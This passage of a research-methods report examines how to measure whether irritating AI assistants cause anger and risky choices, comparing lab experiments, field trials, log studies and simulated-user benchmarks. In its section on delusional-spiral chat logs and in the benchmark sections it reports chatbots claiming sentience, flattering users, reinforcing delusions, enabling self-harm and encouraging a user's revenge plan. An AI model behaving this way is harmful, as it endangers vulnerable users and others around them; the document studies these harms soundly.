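4. A day later and a week later, participants rate their feelings again and make another paid choice between a safe and a risky option. Only after that do the researchers explain that the assistant was irritating on purpose.

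Before the experiment, independent raters should confirm that the two assistants are equally accurate, and a toxicity classifier should give both low scores. If the irritating assistant still made people angrier, that would be an effect that a content evaluation misses, regardless of the results of the balloon task.

Participants have to rate their anger before the balloon task. White and colleagues found that the task itself can cause unpleasant feelings, and a later rating would mix those with anger at the assistant. If half the participants skip the rating, researchers can see whether being asked about anger changes what people do next.

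Half the balloon tasks could reward boldness, and half could punish it by having every balloon burst within 20 pumps. If the irritating assistant made people pump more in both versions, it would have made them bolder. If it also cost them money in the version that punishes boldness, they would have been worse off, as the working definition of a harmful emotional effect requires.

Experiments of this length are practical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. If the assistant is irritating, the angriest people may quit first, so researchers should promise payment for the later steps in advance and report how many people left each group. They also have to justify leaving people annoyed for a week without an explanation, which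 is easier if the provocation is mild and they tell everyone at the start that some details will come later.

### Why measuring anger in the middle is not enough

Suppose the irritating assistant makes people angrier and also makes them pump more. It would be natural to conclude that the anger caused the extra pumping. A mediation analysis seems to test this with two equations, in which "assistant" is 1 for the irritating version and 0 for the neutral one:

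anger = constant + a × assistant

pumps = constant + c × assistant + b × anger

The estimated effect "through anger" is a × b. If the assistant raises anger by 10 points (a) and each point of anger goes with 0.04 more pumps per balloon (b), that effect is 0.4 more pumps per balloon.

Random assignment makes the estimate of a trustworthy, but not the estimate of b, because chance decided who got which assistant and not how angry each person became within a group. Impulsive people might get angrier at any assistant and also pump more on any balloon. Then b could be 0.04 even if anger had no effect on pumping, and the analysis would still attribute 0.4 pumps to anger. It could do so even if both groups pumped the same amount, because c = −0.4 would cancel the 0.4. The experiment with the faulty computer game, in which Beisswingert and colleagues attributed extra gambling to anger, has this weakness.

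Another difficulty is identifying which reactions to an AI affect later behaviour. In the three-week trial, the flattering AI narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask an AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family. According to the published analyses, feeling understood accounted for 59% of that effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and positive feelings for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they can't be separate shares of one effect. People who felt understood presumably also tended to find the AI helpful and enjoy talking to it, and the analyses can't show which of these reactions mattered.

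An irritating assistant would also affect more than users' anger. The polite style that Cox and colleagues tested reduced guilt as well as anger. A reply can also change behaviour by influencing what people think about. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict, which may partly explain why readers were less willing to make amends.

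Researchers could get better evidence by changing the anger itself. Just before the balloon task, a member of staff could message a randomly chosen half of each group to apologise for any trouble and confirm the bonus. If anger causes the extra pumping, the irritating assistant should have less effect on people who got the apology. Half of the neutral group needs the apology too, because a kind message might change how people gamble even if they aren't angry.

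The message would have to work well. The validation that Li and Shih tested had only a small effect on anger, and only 62% of the people who received it recognised it as validation. A prompt apology for a minor problem may work better, since someone can fix the cause of the anger.

Even then, the apology might restore people's sense of control as well as calm them. Researchers could be more confident that anger caused the extra risk-taking if both faded at the same rate, and if an assistant that made people equally anxious didn't increase risk-taking.

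### How many people it would take

For two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level (two-sided) takes about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The table starts from the balloon experiments by Ferrer and colleagues.

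| Assumed effect on risk-taking | d | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the pooled effect of anger on men | 0.54 | about 54 | about 108 |
| As large as the pooled effect on everyone | 0.17 | about 540 | about 1,080 |
| Half the pooled effect on everyone | 0.085 | about 2,170 | about 4,340 |

These numbers are illustrations. The pooled effect of 0.17 has a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.65, so the true effect may be zero, in which case no sample would be large enough to find it. Halving it for a chatbot is also a guess, made because blunt advice from a chatbot angered people much less than writing about an infuriating event or watching an infuriating film did.

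The last row is probably the safest to plan for. If the true d were 0.085, a study with 54 people per group would have about a 7% chance of a significant result. To be significant, a result would need a d of at least 0.38, more than four times the true effect, and about one in nine significant results would point in the wrong direction. A small study reporting a large effect of chatbot anger on gambling would therefore be weak evidence.

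Other parts of the design increase the number of participants needed. If a fifth of participants dropped out before the follow-up, researchers would have to recruit about 2,700 per group to end up with 2,170. Even if the apology removed the effect completely, showing that would take four times as many people in total as showing the effect itself. If the apology removed only half the effect, showing that would take sixteen times as many.

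A large study would be useful even if it found no effect. With 2,170 people per group, the 95% interval extends only about 0.06 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out all but very small average effects on that task.

### Small effects and very many users

Maier and colleagues argue that even small systematic differences in AI advice could shift behaviour across a population, because so many people use chatbots. The same could be true of anger. Suppose 2% of users would make a seriously reckless choice soon after a chat with a neutral assistant. Suppose also that willingness to take risks follows a bell curve, and that an irritating assistant shifts everyone up by 0.085 standard deviations (d = 0.085), which is too little to notice in a single conversation. The share would then rise to about 2.45%, or roughly 4,500 more reckless choices per million users.

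The result depends on d, which is uncertain. Using the two ends of the pooled interval gives a range from 11,000 fewer reckless choices per million users to 60,000 more. A known small effect can matter across many users, but multiplying an uncertain effect by the number of users doesn't make it more certain. It also magnifies any bias in the experiment. If cautious people were slightly more likely to quit the irritating group, the resulting difference could be as large as the effect itself.

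Effects don't necessarily build up with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which people rated their mood before and after each conversation. An AI that sought a relationship with them improved their mood by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided doing so (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7). The benefit shrank over repeated conversations and didn't lead to better psychosocial health. Irritation could likewise fade as people get used to an assistant's manner, or it could grow each time the assistant repeats a mistake. In the three-week trial of flattering AI, the small shift towards asking an AI for advice appeared early and lasted throughout.

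A developer also can't assume the chatbot added all the anger users feel after a chat, because the alternative, such as waiting 40 minutes on the phone, might have made them angrier. And most people don't face a risky decision right after closing a chat window. They make dinner or go back to work, and the anger may have gone by the time they next decide something important.

A small average effect is therefore most worrying when users make a risky choice soon after the chat. People using an assistant in a betting or share-trading app, for example, may place a bet or an order within the next minute. Even there, the average could be small because most users don't react at all while a few react strongly. The harm to those few would be much larger than the average, and a developer would have to find out who they are.

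## Laboratory experiments and field studies compared

In a laboratory, researchers can show that an irritating assistant changed what people did next, but usually only for a small choice a few minutes later. In field studies, they observe people in ordinary life, where choices matter more but conditions are harder to control. Some field studies use random assignment, so the two kinds overlap. The table compares six designs by how well they show cause and effect, how closely they resemble real use, how long they follow people, whether they would detect a severe harm that affects one user in thousands, and what ethical problems they raise.

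| Design | Proof of cause | Realism | Duration | Rare severe cases | Main ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Strong | Low | Minutes to an hour | Almost none | Upsetting people on purpose |
| Random assignment over weeks | Strong for whatever chance decides | Medium | Weeks | Very few | Harm that builds up during the study |
| Logs of a live service | Weak | High | Months or years | Many, if the software recognises them | Privacy |
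| Covert experiment on a live service | Strong | High | Days or longer | Many, if anyone records them | No real consent |
| Natural experiment | Fairly strong | High | Hours to years | Many, if official records include them | Few, because researchers change nothing |
| Collected cases of harm | Weak | High | Months or years | Nothing else | Very sensitive data |

### What control buys and what it costs

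Laboratory experiments are the best way to find out which feature of a reply makes people angry. Researchers write both replies being compared, so they can change only the wording and keep the facts and the outcome the same. They can ask about anger seconds later and offer a choice with money at stake before anything else happens to the participant. To test whether anger drives the choice, they can calm a random half of each group and see whether that half chooses differently.

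In a laboratory, researchers can also create a situation when they need it. In *Football Fan Aggression*, fans saw a summary of a match that their team had lost to its main rival. They could then give hot sauce to a supporter of that rival, who had to eat it. The researchers chose a laboratory so that they could isolate individual causes and observe aggression directly instead of relying on fans' own reports.

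The drawback of this control is that sessions are short, stakes are small and the participants are paid volunteers. Ludlage's participants chatted with the rude bot for about four minutes, which is too short to show what happens when an assistant repeats the same mistake every working day for a year. A pump in the balloon task risks a few dollars at most. Volunteers also know that someone is watching them and that they will be paid however badly the chatbot behaves, and few urgently need what it refuses to give.

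These differences can bias the results in opposite directions. Volunteers probably get less angry than a customer who has lost real money, so a laboratory experiment may underestimate the anger. But every volunteer is offered a gamble while still angry, which rarely happens after an ordinary chat, so the experiment may overestimate how often anger affects a choice.

Small studies are also nearly blind to rare harms. If nobody in a study of n people comes to serious harm, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the p for which

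(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a study of 100 participants observes no cases of a harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is still about 3%, or 30,000 people per million users. Proving that a chatbot causes a rare harm takes far more participants than observing one case. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one person in 1,000 to two in 1,000.

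### Random assignment over four weeks

Researchers can randomly assign participants and still let them use a real product at home. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a 28-day ChatGPT trial that was larger than most laboratory studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full.

The researchers recruited American adults online and paid them $100 for completing the study. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined three modes of interaction with three types of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice instructed to stay formal whatever the user's mood, and an engaging voice instructed to express feelings openly. Participants either chose their own topics, discussed an assigned personal topic, such as what they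 were most grateful for, or discussed an assigned impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology. Everyone had to use the account for at least five minutes a day.

Participants filled in questionnaires on four outcomes. "Emotional dependence" covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. "Problematic use" covered compulsive use that harmed other parts of life. The table shows end-of-trial differences in points on each scale, adjusted for participants' earlier scores and how long they used ChatGPT each day.

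| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people (0 to 5) | No significant difference reported | +0.03, not significant | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

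The differences are small, and the adjustment for daily use makes them harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text, so the assigned version changed how long people used it. Adjusting for use means comparing a typical member of the engaging-voice group, who spoke for about six minutes a day, with an unusually keen member of the text group who typed for that long, which partly undoes the random assignment.

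The last column shows a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used ChatGPT more. In Phang and colleagues' analysis of the same trial, participants who had less contact with other people at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09).

None of the four main outcomes was anger, although the conversations contained at least one likely cause of it. Rating software judged that 14% of the engaging voice's messages ignored the user's boundaries, for instance by failing to notice discomfort, compared with 3% of the chatbot's text messages. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they finished a thought. Many people would find that irritating, but the published results don't show whether these participants did.

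The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. Some of the others dropped out, and the researchers excluded the rest for missing three days in a row, returning a survey late or exchanging too few messages. The nine groups were similar in size, with 109 people on average and 99 in the smallest, so no version seems to have lost far more people than the others. But different kinds of people may have quit each version. For example, anyone who quit in the first week because they found the engaging voice unbearable is missing from the results.

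Even a trial of 981 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who suffers a harm that affects one user in 1,000. A live service with hundreds of millions of users would have many such cases in its records.

### What conversation logs reveal

Logs record what people do when no researcher has given them a task, and they include users who would never volunteer for a study. In the other half of their project, Phang and colleagues used software to label more than three million ChatGPT conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

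Their software used a language model to check a conversation for the five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence. If the model found one, it answered yes, no or unsure to up to 20 narrower questions, such as whether the user was seeking comfort or the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers kept only these labels, and nobody read the conversations from the live service.

Two of the 20 questions relate to anger. One covers distress when the chatbot is unavailable and mentions frustration when it fails to do what the user wants. The other covers excessive swearing and demeaning language by the user. But the model applied a narrow question only if the conversation had first matched a related broad theme. A customer who swore at ChatGPT about a refund, without seeming lonely or dependent, could therefore be recorded as showing no sign of frustration or swearing.

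The greater weakness of logs is that users choose how to use the service. In an early sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned voice at random in the trial, they found no clear evidence that it made people more emotional. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A log study of anger would face the same problem, because people who are already annoyed may be the ones who ask for a refund or demand blunt answers.

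Following the same users over time helps only a little. Over the weeks, some heavy users' conversations became more emotional and others less, but most changed little. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in a user's life, such as a divorce, had caused a change. Logs also end when the user closes the window, so they don't show what an angry user did next, such as driving badly or going to bed.

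### Facebook's covert experiment

A company can establish causation by randomly changing its service for some users without telling them. These users don't have to volunteer, can't guess the purpose, and rarely drop out. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes such an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, which ran for a week in January 2012.

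Facebook's News Feed shows people a selection of their friends' posts. For one group, the researchers hid some posts with positive words, and for another they hid some with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, for which the researchers hid a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in what users wrote.

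People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand than their control group (d = 0.02), and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones. The published effect size for the rise in negative words is d = 0.001, but the test result beside it implies about 0.01. The researchers could detect effects this small because about 155,000 people in each group posted something that week.

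Kramer and colleagues argue that even an effect this small would change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt. People may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different, or keep good news to themselves when their friends seem unhappy. The researchers point out that people also used more negative words when positive posts were hidden, which simple copying can't explain, although tact might explain it. They also counted all negative words together, so the results don't separate anger from sadness.

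The experiment became notorious because users didn't know they were part of it. According to the paper, they had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy, as every user does on joining. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its programme for protecting research participants didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

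In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal requires authors to follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy for research on people, under which researchers should usually do both. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow it.

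Nobody knew before Facebook's experiment how large its effect would be. The only entry requirement reported in the paper is viewing Facebook in English, so a severely depressed user could have been in the group that saw fewer cheerful posts. Facebook's defenders could argue that it changes what people see all the time and that the effect was trivial. A chatbot company that secretly made its replies more irritating would have an even weaker defence, because it would expect to make people angry.

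### Football results and family violence

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control provokes people almost at random. Card and Dahl (2010), in *Family Violence and Football*, studied unexpected defeats of American football teams. Of the field studies described here, theirs comes closest to observing an incidental emotion lead to serious harm.

Bad teams lose more often than good ones, and places with bad teams may differ in other ways, so comparing violence after wins and losses could mislead. Card and Dahl dealt with this by using the point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect a team to win, which predicts results without bias. Among games with the same spread, who wins is close to random, so any difference in violence between places whose team won and places whose team lost is probably due to the result.

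They matched 866 Sunday games played by six teams between 1995 and 2006 with reports from 763 police agencies. Their model has roughly this form:

log(expected incidents) = the agency's usual level + season and weather + λ × upset loss + terms for other results

An *upset loss* is a defeat in a game the local team was expected to win by at least four points. Upset losses increased violence at home by men against their wives and girlfriends by about 10%, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.1. Surprise wins and losses in games that were expected to be close had no significant effect.

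The timing supports a short-lived emotion as the cause. After games that began at 1 p.m., violence rose between 3 and 6 p.m., when those games ended. After games that began at 4 p.m., it rose between 6 and 9 p.m. By late evening, neither effect was significant. The later games included only 16 upset losses, which makes this pattern less certain. The effect was also larger for games that mattered more, at 20% against a traditional rival compared with 8% against other teams.

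A laboratory experiment could not have found this 10% rise in partner violence. Police in the sample recorded about 13 incidents per million people on a typical Sunday afternoon and evening, so the rise amounts to about one extra incident per million. The victim is also someone other than the person who watched the game. A study of chatbots that measured only harm to users would miss a case in which an infuriating reply led a user to hit their partner.

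Card and Dahl did not measure what the men felt. They assumed that defeat caused an emotional shock that made some men lose control, but the shock could have been anger, disappointment or worry about a lost bet. Some men may also have drunk more after a defeat. Police records leave out unreported violence, which was about half of the total according to a national survey. And violence isn't risk-taking, so the result is little evidence about gambling or investing.

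It is also unclear whether the effect still exists. In *‘Family Violence and Football’ at 15*, Collins (2026) repeated the analysis with data from 2000 to 2024, covering 16 teams and 2,789 police agencies, and found no significant effect of upset losses. But the published summary implies that teams lost 76% of the games they were expected to win, compared with 28% in Card and Dahl's data. Favourites can't lose that often if the odds are accurate, so a coding or labelling error is likely. Until someone resolves this, the new result is weak evidence against the old one.

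Collins also describes a 2026 study in which Arnesen and Matsuzawa found a rise of about 10% after upset losses in states that had legalised sports betting, but no rise in other states. If that is right, losing money may matter as much as disappointment over the game.

### Starting from people who came to harm

When a harm is too rare for an experiment, researchers can find people who have already suffered it and examine what preceded it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat histories of 19 people who developed delusions while using chatbots, such as the belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, many through a support group. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

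The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read, so the researchers used a language model to label them with 28 codes. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21% of their messages. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of those cases, but encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged those thoughts.

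One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. A four-minute experiment would never produce a conversation like this, in which someone is furious, blames a particular group and is encouraged to act. A developer who reads such a log learns what can go wrong and what to look for in other conversations.

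The logs can't show how often this happens or what caused it, because Moore and colleagues included only logs with signs of delusions and had no comparison group. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, but that may not explain the delusions. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models endorse users far more than people do, so sycophancy may also be common in conversations that harm nobody.

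A *case-control* study could compare the chat logs of people who came to harm with those of similar, unharmed people who used the same chatbot equally heavily. Suppose the chatbot had encouraged the anger of 12 out of 20 harmed users and 4 out of 20 unharmed users. The odds of encouragement would be 12 to 8 among harmed users and 4 to 16 among unharmed users, which gives an odds ratio of 6. That would be a good reason to investigate further, but it would not prove that the encouragement caused harm, because someone who is becoming unwell may also draw more encouragement out of a chatbot.

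### Consent, stopping rules and debriefing

Researchers can ask for informed consent without revealing everything, which addresses the usual objection that people who know they are in a study of anger will behave differently. They can say that the study compares versions of an assistant, that some versions may be frustrating, and that they will explain the details at the end. Phang and colleagues thought that users of a live service should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so they recruited separate volunteers for their trial. But people who opt in may be calmer or more patient than those who don't.

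Field experiments can also avoid making anyone angrier. A developer could leave half the users with the current assistant and give the rest a version that should be less irritating and is at least as accurate. This comparison is just as informative as one that gives half the users a more irritating assistant. But if the current assistant is known to cause serious distress, the developer should fix it for everyone.

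Researchers running a study that lasts for weeks should set a stopping rule before they see any results. Suppose 300 people use each version, and about 1% would report severe distress in any week anyway. The researchers could agree to pause a version if eight or more of its users report severe distress in the same week. A harmless version would trigger this rule by chance in about one week in 100, while a version that tripled the rate would trigger it in about two weeks out of three. The study also needs a rule that anyone who reports thoughts of suicide hears from a trained person that day.

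Fang and colleagues checked participants' daily use for extremes and found none. They also provided details of mental health support with every survey. Checking daily use suits a study of dependence, but time spent would be a poor warning sign for anger, because an angry user may leave early.

Stopping rules also limit what researchers can learn from an experiment. Ethical researchers step in before distress becomes severe, so their results can't show how bad the outcome would have been. Evidence about the worst outcomes has to come from records and collected cases of harm that occurred outside experiments.

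*Debriefing*, in which researchers explain the study afterwards, should include participants who quit. If nobody contacts them, they will go on believing that the assistant was simply bad.

Excluding vulnerable users would make a study safer but would understate the harm, because the experiments on eating and drinking found larger effects among people who were dieting or drank to cope. As a compromise, researchers could begin with people at low risk, then admit vulnerable people only to comparisons between the current assistant and a gentler one, with a clinician available.

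### Who can see the data

Outside researchers can run laboratory experiments, but only the company that runs a chatbot can search its logs. In Phang and colleagues' project, OpenAI staff analysed the live conversations, while the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions. OpenAI published the questions it gave the model, so others can reuse them, but nobody outside the company can check the model's labels against the conversations. Moore and colleagues had to find their 19 logs through a support group, journalists and public appeals.

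They want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody was clearly hurt, because these may reveal warning signs early. Companies reasonably object that removing names from months of intimate conversation doesn't make it anonymous. Researchers could instead send their analysis to the company, which would run it and return only totals, and an auditor would check that the company ran the analysis as written. Users can also donate their own logs.

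The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data on the risks their services create. The law would help researchers study a chatbot only if regulators classified it as one of these services.

Even a company's complete logs wouldn't show what users did after a conversation. To find out, researchers need people who agree to link their conversations with other records, such as trades or betting deposits. People might reasonably refuse to let a chatbot company see those records, so an independent body should hold them.

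### A sequence that uses both

No design does well on all five points, but researchers could use the designs in an order that lets each make up for another's weaknesses.

1. **Find the situations.** With users' permission, researchers search logs for replies after which people swear, complain or leave, and they collect reports of serious harm. This would settle which situations are worth testing. It wouldn't show what caused the reactions.
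2. **Test the wording in a laboratory.** They compare those replies with alternatives that are just as accurate, then offer a paid choice, as in the experiment on the whole chain. This would settle whether the wording causes anger and whether it changes an unrelated choice within minutes. Adding an apology would help show whether anger is the reason.
3. **Assign versions for several weeks.** Among users who opt in, a random half keep the current assistant and the rest get a less irritating one. After some chats they rate their anger, and each evening they report any arguments, bets, drinking or near-misses on the road. This would settle whether the effect occurs in ordinary life, how long it lasts and whether people get used to the irritation.
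4. **Stagger the release.** If the new version does better, the developer gives it to everyone, but chance decides which accounts get it first. Researchers compare the two groups' records, where users have agreed to share them. With hundreds of thousands of people, this could settle whether the wording changes the rate of harms too rare for the earlier stages.
5. **Compare severe cases with similar users.** A case-control study of people who came to serious harm would show whether infuriating replies were unusually common beforehand. It would also help reveal dangers that the first stage had missed.

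The third stage would be expensive. If researchers needed 2,170 people per group in the final analysis and kept only 39% of those who enrolled, as in the ChatGPT trial, they would have to recruit about 5,600 per group.

Whether to run each stage should depend on the results of the previous one. If two replies cause the same anger in the laboratory, there is little reason to spend weeks comparing their effects on anger. If one causes more anger but doesn't change the paid choice, the third stage is still worth running, because the anger may build up over weeks and people's own decisions involve more than a few dollars. If people with the new assistant take fewer risks but are just as angry as everyone else, something other than anger is probably responsible.

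## Judging models without measuring people

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the one for Claude Fable 5.1, too soon for a four-week trial of the older model to have finished. Developers need tests they can run on every new model within days, so they rely on *proxy measures*. A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for the effect on users, such as how often a model writes a certain kind of reply. It is useful only if it predicts that effect.

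### Detecting risky replies

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describe one such proxy, software that reads a chatbot's replies and flags eight behaviours that earlier research links to psychological harm. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, the chatbot asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user spy on someone.

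The researchers chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, that they could define narrowly, and that a reader could recognise in a single reply. They built the detector in four steps:

1. For each behaviour, they generated 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke it. They ran these mainly on three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, and collected 47,062 usable replies.
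2. A language model checked the replies for all eight behaviours, three times each, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive. One person labelled a sample of 2,959 cases independently and agreed with the model on 92.4%.
3. The researchers converted each reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, then trained a simple classifier for each behaviour on those numbers. These classifiers are very cheap to run.
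4. They set the classifiers to pass on anything suspicious to a language model acting as judge. The software flags a reply only if the classifier and the judge agree.

On replies that a person had labelled, about 86% of this two-stage detector's flags were correct (precision 0.86), and it caught about 76% of the cases it should have caught (recall 0.76), averaged over the eight behaviours. It needed 73% fewer calls to the judge than a system that sent the judge every reply. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with older OpenAI models, it needed 97% fewer calls because few replies looked suspicious.

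A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a detector catches 76% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other replies. If 30% of replies show the behaviour, 97% of its flags will be correct, but if only one reply in 1,000 does, that falls to 7%. Akpinar and colleagues deliberately filled their test set with likely cases, so the 0.86 measured on it is a poor guide to precision in everyday use. On excerpts from Replika, a companion app, they estimate that about 76% of flags were correct.

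They also report that on WildChat the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. A detector that needs the judge's agreement can't flag more replies than the judge does, so they probably made an error and may have swapped the two numbers.

Akpinar and colleagues do not claim that a flagged reply harms anyone. An affectionate remark may be harmless to one user and part of a damaging pattern for another, and the damage may take months to appear. The text of a reply isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the researchers recommend tracking flags over whole conversations. In logs from people who had developed delusions, a reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to get a given flag if the previous reply had the same one. The researchers say only a separate study of users over time could show which patterns lead to harm.

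The eight behaviours do not include provoking anger, so the curt refusal of a refund would pass all eight checks. Most of the behaviours are warm, and many users probably enjoy them, at least at first.

Someone could add behaviours that do anger people. Open disapproval of a user's plans is a good candidate, because Cox and colleagues' experiment linked it to anger and a rater could spot it in one reply. A refusal that names no alternative is another good candidate. A chatbot that gives the same useless answer five times would be harder to catch, since each answer looks fine on its own.

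### Conversations with simulated users

Simulated users let testers see how a model behaves as a conversation goes wrong. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of scenarios based on real cases. It starts from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5 then varied the person's age, sex, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios, and wrote the user's side of each conversation. In one scenario, an angry teenager is arguing with their parents about limits on screen time, and the danger is that the chatbot will encourage the resentment.

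Four models replied to these messages, and a smaller version of GPT-5 rated whether each reply would make harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of replies as making harm more likely. GPT-5 did best, with about 87% of its replies rated helpful, compared with about 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. When neutral replies were excluded, 55% of replies in the homicide scenarios and 23% in the depression scenarios were rated as making harm more likely.

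This setup can't measure how replies affect a user's emotions, because GPT-5 wrote every user message in advance. The simulated teenager gets angrier as scripted, whether the chatbot's replies are calming or inflammatory. The judge was also given each scenario's expected ending, which may have biased its verdicts.

The same limit applies to psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted 12-turn conversations introduced in *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025). In half of them, the user states delusions and dangerous plans openly, and in the rest hides them behind innocent-sounding requests. A judge scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 (challenged it) to 2 (reinforced it). Eight models averaged 0.91, ranging from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did worse when the user hid the delusions and plans.

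A more recent study, *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), replaces the script with a language model that answers the chatbot as the conversation unfolds. It uses 30 fictional people based on reports of real cases, each run through matched conversations with and without a delusion. When the simulated user was distressed but not delusional, all six models tested confirmed delusional ideas in fewer than 6% of replies. When the user was also delusional, the figure stayed below 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but rose to between 41% and 61% for the other four. Because the conversations were otherwise similar, the delusion probably caused the increase.

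But the simulated user's distress still followed a preset schedule. In one version, the instructions called for four turns without distress, four with mild distress, four with moderate distress and four that included thoughts of harm. The user would have got worse even if the chatbot had said exactly the right thing. The study is therefore good evidence of how models respond to distress, but it can't show whether they cause or relieve it.

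Human raters may also struggle to agree on which replies are infuriating. Aquilina and colleagues measured agreement between trained raters on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.88 on whether a reply directed the user to help, but only 0.27 on whether it dismissed the user's emotions. Being dismissed is a likely cause of anger. If trained raters can't agree on which replies are dismissive, a model trained on their labels will not learn much about dismissiveness, and it may be better to ask the person who received the reply.

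### Whether simulated users react like people

A tester could drop the timetable, let the simulated user respond freely and then ask how angry it is. That would work only if simulated users react to replies as people do, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did. AI assistants also completed more tasks with the simulators than with people. A company that tested its refund chatbot on such simulators would probably conclude that its customers were calmer than they really are. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in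 coding and writing tasks.

Disagreement is a closer test of irritation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared real and simulated users' replies after an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the real user believed. The main GPT simulator's level of pushback changed far less between the two cases than real users' did, and the simulator often just repeated its request. It objected mainly when the assistant had made a factual error. Blunt but correct advice angered people in Cox and colleagues' experiment, and this simulator would miss that kind of reaction. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users, so a test's result could depend on which model plays the user.

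The final link is harder still, because anger would have to change a simulated user's choices in the same way it changes a person's. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether emotion affects how language models gamble. The researchers had four small open models write a scene that would evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness without naming the emotion. With that scene in its context, each model then played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of heavy penalties. The other two pay $50 a card but make money overall, and people usually learn to prefer them.

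On average, the emotional scenes did not significantly change the models' choices. Anger had effects in some set-ups, but they were inconsistent. After an angry scene, one Qwen model settled on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, while OpenAI's open model settled later. Testers who used these two models as simulated users would reach opposite conclusions about whether anger makes people stop exploring sooner or later.

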